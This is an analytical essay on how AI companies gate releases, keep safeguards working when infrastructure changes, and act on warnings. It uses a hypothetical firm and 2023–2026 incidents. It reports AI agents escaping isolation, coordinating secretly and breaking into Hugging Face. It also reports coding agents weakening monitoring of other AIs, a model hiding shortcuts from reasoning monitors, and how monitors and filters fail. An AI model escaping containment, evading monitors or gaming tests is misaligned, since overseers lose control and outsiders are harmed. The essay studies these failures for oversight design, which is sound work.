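Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them to users. In *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Keach Hagey describes a meeting of OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022. Altman told them that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

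Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had not approved the tests. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The paperwork story concerns a conflict that ended with Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, and people on both sides have reasons to remember it in their own favour. The Indian test is better established because Microsoft confirmed it. Neither case is evidence that users were harmed. In both, the directors learned of the missing approvals by asking or by chance.

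A company can check this automatically. Marlow's servers load a new version only if it has a recorded approval, apart from urgent security fixes, which the interpreter reviews within two days. The internal auditor also compares launch dates with approval dates every quarter. An approval dated after the launch is worth investigating, and so is a gate that has never blocked an update. If one update in 12 has a serious fault, the chance that 40 in a row are sound is only 3%, so 40 straight approvals probably mean that the building teams are withdrawing their bad updates before the review or that the gate is failing to catch them.

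Other launches went through a safety review, but with little time for it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing for GPT-4o, first released that May, into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

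In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests let it balance speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI has a point, since automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team two weeks. But its own framework separates these tests from "deep dives", which include expert attacks on the model and laboratory studies and can't be shortened in the same way. The number of days alone is therefore a poor measure of care, and it is more useful to ask which slow tests the company dropped to meet the release date.

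### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026 through several pauses that covered different work. Fortune (2026) called it the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then approved tasks to restart one at a time. In early August, an upcoming model called Astra did surprisingly well in tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all work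 on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses reward signals, on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

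In that situation, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development, and continued some Astra training and testing that met the new security rules. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether rules written during those weeks count as the specified safeguards. However, OpenAI acted earlier than the framework required, when it could not rule out that the threshold had been reached. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

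OpenAI did not say who made the decision to pause, as The Next Web noted, and its statements use "we" throughout. Under the framework's rules, Altman or someone he had named should have made it. The statements also leave out whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, whether anyone opposed it and whether the board's committee reviewed it. These details matter because if the chief executive wanted the pause from the start, it doesn't show whether anyone else could have forced one.

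More pauses followed at both OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Until each task was cleared |
| OpenAI | August | Astra work below the new security standard | Until moved to secure systems |
| OpenAI | Announced in August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
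| OpenAI | Announced in August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given |
| Anthropic | Announced around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training and testing of the strongest models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's 11-day stop followed an incident in which a model in training got round the network barriers and reached the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the changes but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier"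 instead of ad hoc decisions.

By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the November delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month gap.

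Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before the model can help with research on more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as experimental. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Still, a fixed wait has an advantage over a pause because staff know about it beforehand and nobody has to win an argument for it each time.

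The pauses are evidence that safety concerns can stop expensive work at these companies, even as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But most of the pauses followed an incident or an alarming test, and in each case the company's own management announced the decision. The public record contains no case from 2026 in which a safety officer or board committee stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

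Some staff evidently doubt that release checks will stop unsafe models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

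OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The phrase "many employees" gives no number, and people who talk to reporters tend to be the worried ones. The models were also still unreleased, which is consistent with working release checks. By then, OpenAI had held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

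### Independence in spaceflight and banking

AI companies have had launch gates for only a few years, so the best evidence on whether independence helps comes from other fields. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but the flight's managers did not obtain them.

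The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. Safety staff could approve the programme's analyses or argue against them in meetings where the other side nearly always had more information. The board called for a separate technical authority that would set the technical requirements, decide on every exception to them and verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

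This is close to a design for a launch gate, and it includes two things that AI companies' frameworks tend to leave out. The authority has a budget that the programme can't cut, and it controls exceptions as well as rules. Without that control over exceptions, the product team at Marlow could ask the head of product to waive the six days of testing, and the veto would never be used.

We can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether the reforms worked. Two of the first 113 flights ended in fatal accidents. The 22 flights after Columbia had none, but at the earlier accident rate there was a 68% chance of that. The board also had only one disaster to explain. An inquiry into a disaster will nearly always find some weakness in the organisation, but plenty of organisations with the same weakness are never investigated because they have had no disaster.

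In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared more than 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were, based partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

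Banks that scored higher on the index one year had less *tail risk* the next year. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days. The higher-scoring banks also had a higher return on assets, which suggests that strong risk managers did not simply block profitable business. Banks that scored high before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it.

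As the study acknowledges, a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer's standing results from the bank's caution rather than causing it. Comparing each bank with itself over time helps, but a new chief executive could change both the officer's standing and the bank's lending at once. Independence is also probably easier at banks than at AI companies. Banks have decades of data on bad loans, regulators examine them, and they bear most of their own losses, whereas the harm from an AI assistant's dangerous advice falls mostly on its users.

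The index is still useful to someone designing a release gate because it measures rank, pay and access to the board, but not formal veto power. A safety officer with a formal veto, a junior title and no contact with directors would have scored badly.

### Whether builders stop thinking about safety

A common objection to giving one team a veto over dangerous launches is that everyone else will take less care. Engineers may submit whatever they have built and rely on that team to find the problems. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed already assumed that another team had checked the product.

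Suppose Marlow's builders catch 80% of serious faults by themselves, so 20% reach users. A gate that catches 70% of the faults they miss cuts this to 6%. If the builders relax and catch only half the faults, 15% reach users, which is still fewer than with no gate. The builders' own catch rate would have to fall below 33% before more faults reached users than with no gate.

If the evaluators find only 30% of the problems the builders miss, however, adding the gate lets more problems through once the share the builders catch falls from 80% to below 71%. The objection is therefore strongest against a hurried review that everyone trusts, and a company that can't evaluate its releases thoroughly should hesitate before telling its engineers that someone else will catch their mistakes.

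The usual response is to leave the burden of proof with the builders. At Marlow, the team that wants to launch has to write down how the update could hurt someone, what it did to prevent that and how it checked. The evaluators look for mistakes in this argument and try to break the model. If they find a fault that the builders should have caught, the update goes back to the end of the queue, which delays it by about a week. OpenAI has moved toward this approach by introducing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

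A team that loses a week for admitting a fault will admit less next time, so Marlow sends an update to the back of the queue only for faults that the builders left out of their argument. A team that reports a problem it couldn't solve keeps its place while the evaluators help look for a solution.

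## Keeping safeguards in place when infrastructure changes

The argument Marlow's builders submit describes an update as the evaluators tested it, with one set of weights, one system prompt and one set of filters, probably on one kind of machine. Users get whatever combination of these the servers use when they send a message. After the launch, the infrastructure team moves traffic between machines, product managers reword the system prompt, and researchers adjust training settings for the next version. Most of these people didn't run the safety tests and may not know which results depended on what they are changing.

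Companies keep changing their infrastructure partly to cut costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's engineers more than halved the cost of running ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and that serving them now takes only a few hundred Nvidia chips. OpenAI hasn't explained how, and nothing suggests that safety suffered. But a saving that large probably required substantial changes to how the model runs, which would make earlier test results weaker evidence of how it behaves now.

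### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks Marlow's assistant whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a dental appointment. The request goes through eight steps in a few seconds, and a safeguard can be lost at any of them even though the user still gets a fluent reply and the server records the request as successful.

| Step | How a safeguard can drop out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
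| The request arrives | A new app or partner connects by a route that skips the filters | Whoever added the route |
| The server looks up the account | The lookup fails, and the server treats a child as an adult | Anyone counting failed lookups |
| The server assembles the system prompt | An old template replaces the current one | Anyone reading the assembled text |
| A filter reads the request | The filter is slow, so the server carries on without it | Infrastructure team, if it counts timeouts |
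| A router picks a machine | The machine has other settings, or runs a smaller model that nobody tested with this prompt | Evaluators, if they test the live service |
| The model writes a reply | A faster way of calculating changes which words it picks | Anyone comparing answers across machines |
| A filter reads the reply | The user has read the reply before the filter finishes | Misuse team |
| The server stores a record | Logging stops on some machines, so reviewers never sample their replies | Reviewers, if they know how many records to expect |

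Large companies run several safeguards at some of these steps. The ones Google applies while its model is answering include AI classifiers, probes of the model's internal activity, text-matching rules and monitors that read its reasoning, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI also uses several layers, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm.

Layered safeguards help less when a single mistake can bypass all of them. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 1,000. If a routing error then sends 1% of traffic past all three, the system misses about 11 in 1,000. Improving any of the filters would hardly change that figure.

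### Changes to the instructions

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard to change because it is ordinary text. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the company used a system prompt to reduce many of the undesirable behaviours it had tested for. Anyone who can edit such a prompt can make the model more or less safe without changing its weights.

xAI had already had two failures of this kind. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of the Grok bot on the social network X, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed that day. xAI said that the change broke its policies and that whoever made it had got round the review of prompt edits. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from editing them without review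 and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

The July failure began with an update to code that ran before the model received its instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and it unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to be engaging. Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

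The engineers could have caught this by comparing the full text that reached the model before and after the update. A review of prompt edits would have missed it, because they were editing code. Somebody watching Grok's public replies overnight could also have stopped it hours earlier, and in May xAI had promised a team to do that monitoring.

Another cause may have been a change xAI made over the 4 July weekend, when it updated its public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed the old instructions. If this edit also contributed, part of the problem came from a deliberate change, and checking that someone had approved it would not have helped. Someone would have had to test how Grok replied to extremist posts with the new wording.

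### Changes to routing and hardware

Server faults can be harder to notice than openly offensive output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic did not mention any safeguard failing, but it normally runs safety evaluations alongside its other checks on such changes, and its evaluations missed all three faults.

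On 5 August, Anthropic's routing began sending some short requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more short requests to those servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

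While the fault lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

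The remaining fault appeared in August 2025, when engineers removed a patch. They had added it in December 2024 because Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and they removed it after rewriting the code because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the patch had also been hiding a different bug, in the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. Without the patch, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. It also replaced a fast approximate calculation with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

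The engineers who changed the traffic on 29 August were best placed to notice the worst of this, since complaints jumped that day, but they had no clear way to connect the complaints with their change. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the tests barely detected the damage, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

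### A change to a training setting

Many companies monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only while the reasoning shows what the model is doing, and a training setting can change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test.

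Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, signs of such cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the same period, so a team that counted only those words would have reported a large improvement.

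This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same. That supports Google's explanation, but two runs are limited evidence.

The researchers who choose the training settings could have noticed the mistake by checking what their scoring system could read. The people who monitor the finished model would bear the consequences but have little chance of finding the cause. They can still give each new version tasks with a known opportunity to cheat and count how often it cheats without mentioning it. According to thezvi, Google also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal.

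### Further cases from 2026

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that by spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month to the environments for its main models and rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10% of the environments had some problem, and reviewers had dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

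A smaller backlog would have taken less time to clear. If a company creates 50 environments a week and can review 30, after ten weeks it has 200 unchecked environments, which would take almost seven weeks to review. It could instead stop adding environments whenever the backlog exceeds one week's reviewing. Researchers would then face short delays throughout the year, which they may resent more than one emergency stop, but fewer faulty environments would reach the model.

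Misunderstandings can also remove a safeguard. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi recounts how a miscommunication gave Anthropic's models open internet access in 141,006 runs of tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

AI agents now make some infrastructure changes. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine engineering work had weakened or left out the monitoring of other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI responded by specifically instructing the automatic reviewer of its agents' work to block such changes. The agents are also not yet reliable at this kind of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they completed, without help, only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models.

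A safeguard can also detect a problem and then fail to stop it. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September, the company's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

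In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any research job within 35 seconds of being told to. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job needs a number from Control Room, and that the software running the model checks the number before producing any output. OpenAI put the check in that software because researchers constantly rewrite the code for their own jobs, whereas all jobs depend on a few shared programs for running models. The company also searches continuously for work that bypasses the system.

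### What safeguards cost in computing power

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model) that it monitored. A detector that uses little compute checks every token and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more. A spokesperson describes the figure as an internal research cost in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it doesn't show how much compute monitoring adds to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

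Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, the chips that run AI models, and monitoring everything they do takes another 200. If the company can't get the extra 200, 833 accelerators do the work and 167 do the monitoring, so a job that took 30 days on all 1,000 takes 36.

If only 40% of the work needs monitoring, the company has to decide which teams lose capacity to it. It can take the capacity from the monitored teams, whose 400 accelerators then do the work of 333. This gives them a reason to run fewer risky jobs, but also a reason to describe a risky job as harmless. Or the company can spread the loss across all teams, which leaves the equivalent of 926 accelerators for useful work and reduces every team's capacity by about 7%. No team then gains by avoiding the monitor, but teams whose work is harmless will complain about losing capacity to other teams' monitoring. Spreading the loss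 is probably safer for a company that can't easily check how teams classify their jobs.

The loss is large but may be tolerable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. However, coding agents speed up the researchers' own work, while monitoring mostly protects other people.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring gets it much earlier warnings. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the activity from the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay probably overstates how well the monitoring would work on a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for.

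Filters on customers' conversations can use much less compute. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers designed to stop people from tricking Claude into giving dangerous help added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. In January 2026 it reported a figure of about 1% for a newer version. For a service on 1,000 accelerators, that would cut the number of extra accelerators from 237 to about ten. The earlier version also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which at Marlow's volume would be 38,000 a day.

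Checking in stages can provide much of the saving. Suppose Marlow has a thorough check that costs $0.004 per reply. Running it on all 10 million replies would cost $40,000 a day, as much as serving them. If the $0.0002 health filter first picks out the 2% that concern health, the two together cost $2,800 a day. But a dangerous reply that the cheap filter misses never reaches the thorough check.

### Marlow's procedure

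Marlow has six safeguards and four routes to the model, so it starts with an inventory of 24 boxes, one for each safeguard on each route. Each box lists an owner, the settings that could disable the safeguard and what the server should do if the safeguard fails. Engineers also record why each odd-looking patch exists, so that nobody removes one as Anthropic did. The first version takes an engineer about two weeks. After that, adding a route takes about half a day longer because someone has to fill in its column, and the servers refuse traffic from any route with an empty box.

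Marlow allows an hour for checking a small change, and the steps are now fixed. An engineer assembles the complete prompt and settings as the server would, compares them with the approved version and runs 200 test questions. The owner of any affected safeguard approves the difference. The servers then compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the assembled text or settings change, and run only versions whose fingerprints have been approved. This would block both changes by an employee who skips the review and code updates that bring back old instructions.

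An approved change goes to 1% of traffic for an hour, then to 10% for three hours, and then to all traffic. Restoring the last approved version skips these stages so that rollbacks aren't delayed.

Marlow's alarm compares the number of requests that enter the service with the number that reach each filter. If a tenth of the traffic goes to machines without filters, the ratio drops to 90% within minutes. Filter alerts would also fall by a tenth, but they may vary that much from day to day. The count of incoming requests should come from a separate system, such as billing, since a machine that skips the filters may skip the usual logs too. The alarm also has to sound when a count stops arriving. Marlow sets it to sound when the ratio falls below 99.9% and asks engineers to announce planned maintenance, which takes them about ten minutes per announcement.

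The ratio shows that a filter received a request, but not that the filter worked. Marlow therefore also sends 300 test requests an hour through the live service that the filters should block. Each starts a new conversation, and they vary in length, account and region, because repeated tests from one account might keep reaching the same healthy machine. Marlow wrote the requests itself, so engineers can read the results without seeing anyone's private conversations.

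If the filters miss one test request in 1,000 when working normally, and Marlow sounds an alarm after three misses in an hour, it gets a false alarm about every 12 days. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks. If the same share bypassed Marlow's filters, the alarm would have a 50% chance of going off in any one hour and a 94% chance within four hours. The tests cost about $29 a day and don't delay any launch. They work less well for faults like Anthropic's, which make answers somewhat worse without causing any single reply to clearly fail.

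Marlow also decides beforehand what happens when a filter stops working. A system *fails open* if it lets requests through without the check, and *fails closed* if it refuses them. Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, all of OpenAI's research jobs lose access to the models. This mostly delays research, but customers may depend on a reply.

If Marlow's medical filter is down for 0.1% of the time, or 43 minutes a month, about 300,000 requests arrive during the outages. Failing open, which means answering without the filter, would let through about three dangerous medical replies. Refusing every request would prevent them but turn everyone away. During outages, Marlow instead uses a crude list of medical words to find the 6,000 or so requests about health and refers those users to a doctor. Marlow makes its fraud filter fail closed, refusing requests it can't check, because a criminal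 can wait for an outage or try to cause one.

Overload needs its own rules, because switching off filters is a tempting way to free capacity. In a busy hour with 600,000 requests, demand might exceed capacity by 5%, and turning off the health filter would free almost exactly that much. Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its model because of demand or server load, and Marlow applies the same rule to its safeguards. When overloaded, Marlow first stops background work such as summarising old chats, then shortens replies to users who don't pay, and then makes some of those users wait. If those users send four in five requests and the first two measures free no capacity, about one in 16 of their requests has to wait.

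The engineer on call can take these steps without asking. Switching off a filter requires its owner's approval, and the servers turn it back on after an hour unless the owner approves again.

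## Passing warnings between teams and acting on them

Marlow's engineer on call has written rules to follow when a server is overloaded, but staff also notice things that no rule covers, often in another team's system. They have to decide whom to tell, and whoever they tell has to decide whether to stop the work. OpenAI's staff faced these decisions several times in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI models being tested got past the barriers meant to isolate them and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected the activity about 54 days after its staff had first seen signs of trouble.

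### From the first sighting to detection

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told or whether it could stop the work. Stopping would have delayed research that probably belonged to someone else. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. One team knew, but the leaders who needed the full information in July never received it.

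On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that they determined this themselves, but "advised" suggests that someone else had the final decision. Stopping the run would have interrupted the researchers' test, and the on-call staff would have had to defend that decision if the alert proved harmless. Because the test measured how well models could hack, signs of hacking may also have looked like normal results.

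Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service, and responders investigating it the next day discovered a serious security breach. The incident response leaders did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier and another team about 40 days earlier. The leaders treated the breach as a fault in one piece of software. Staff closed the hole, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service.

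This was probably the least disruptive moment to stop, because OpenAI had already paused a number of evaluations while it investigated. Waiting longer would have delayed the researchers by a few more days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, but do not say who approved it. The agents went back to the same kind of test, with the same reason to look for a way out, and had found another by the next day.

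The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI knew about it, so nobody could stop it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the monitoring did not alert even the researchers running the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network, and a day later investigators connected it with Hugging Face.

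An independent researcher has since found that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's event. In another case, OpenAI's employees realised that their AI was responsible for an attack only after an outside safety group had found it, two people told Reuters.

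Even someone with all the facts might have hesitated to stop the tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

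The emails were about testing in general. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a launch date doesn't fully explain why its tests continued. But employees who warn about a problem and are told about a launch date have less reason to send another warning.

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people told Reuters that staff had raised security problems with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT. One source said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. That reassignment was probably far more disruptive than a few extra days of waiting in July would have been.

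The advice that on-call staff gave on 27 June is harder to judge. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts that month were false alarms, and if there were hundreds, letting one more run continue would have looked reasonable. A pause alone might not have helped. OpenAI paused its cyber tests in early July, then restarted them while the leaders of its response still did not know the most important fact.

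### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan covers most of these points. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which the team saw in May. OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

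Monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models now feed a system designed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff would pause a run unless they had a reason to let it continue, whereas on 27 June the default was apparently to keep it going. The rule also looks fast enough, since an alert should lead to a pause within about an hour, and the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to broad control of several parts of the company's systems.

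But the 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts, so staff who rate an alert too low won't apply it. When OpenAI published the plan in August, it was still building the software that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

The new arrangements had an early test in September, when a model reached the internet during training. Staff saw the alert quickly but took two and a half hours to stop the run, about five times the limit if the alert counted as severe. Control Room now carries out an order to stop almost at once, but it doesn't shorten the time a hesitant person takes to give the order.

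Stopping also still delays the work of the people who do it. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026), and the training pause in August delayed research further.

OpenAI still hasn't explained why the warnings failed to reach the right people. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and used the stronger "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the problem, and a spokesperson later told Reuters that the review was continuing.

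### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They studied how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the events of May, so the main account of what the staff decided comes from OpenAI.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose who investigated and what they saw. They accept that the short time and the size of the task could justify a narrow scope. The narrow range of dates limits a study of the staff more than a study of the agents, because the first missed warning came a month before the period began. METR has since asked AI companies to let outsiders lead or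 review such inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the three wrote that communications about the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him in person that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of mishandling sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

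Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons and the three have an interest in defending their own version. But colleagues who believe that someone was fired for giving a warning will be slower to give one themselves, even if they are mistaken. A company can reduce this effect by telling staff which rule the person broke and which kinds of report are still safe to make.

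### The Tumbler Ridge account

A warning can also reach people with the authority to act and still lead to a decision they later regret. In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself, according to DW.

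About a dozen employees had debated the posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but they decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral.

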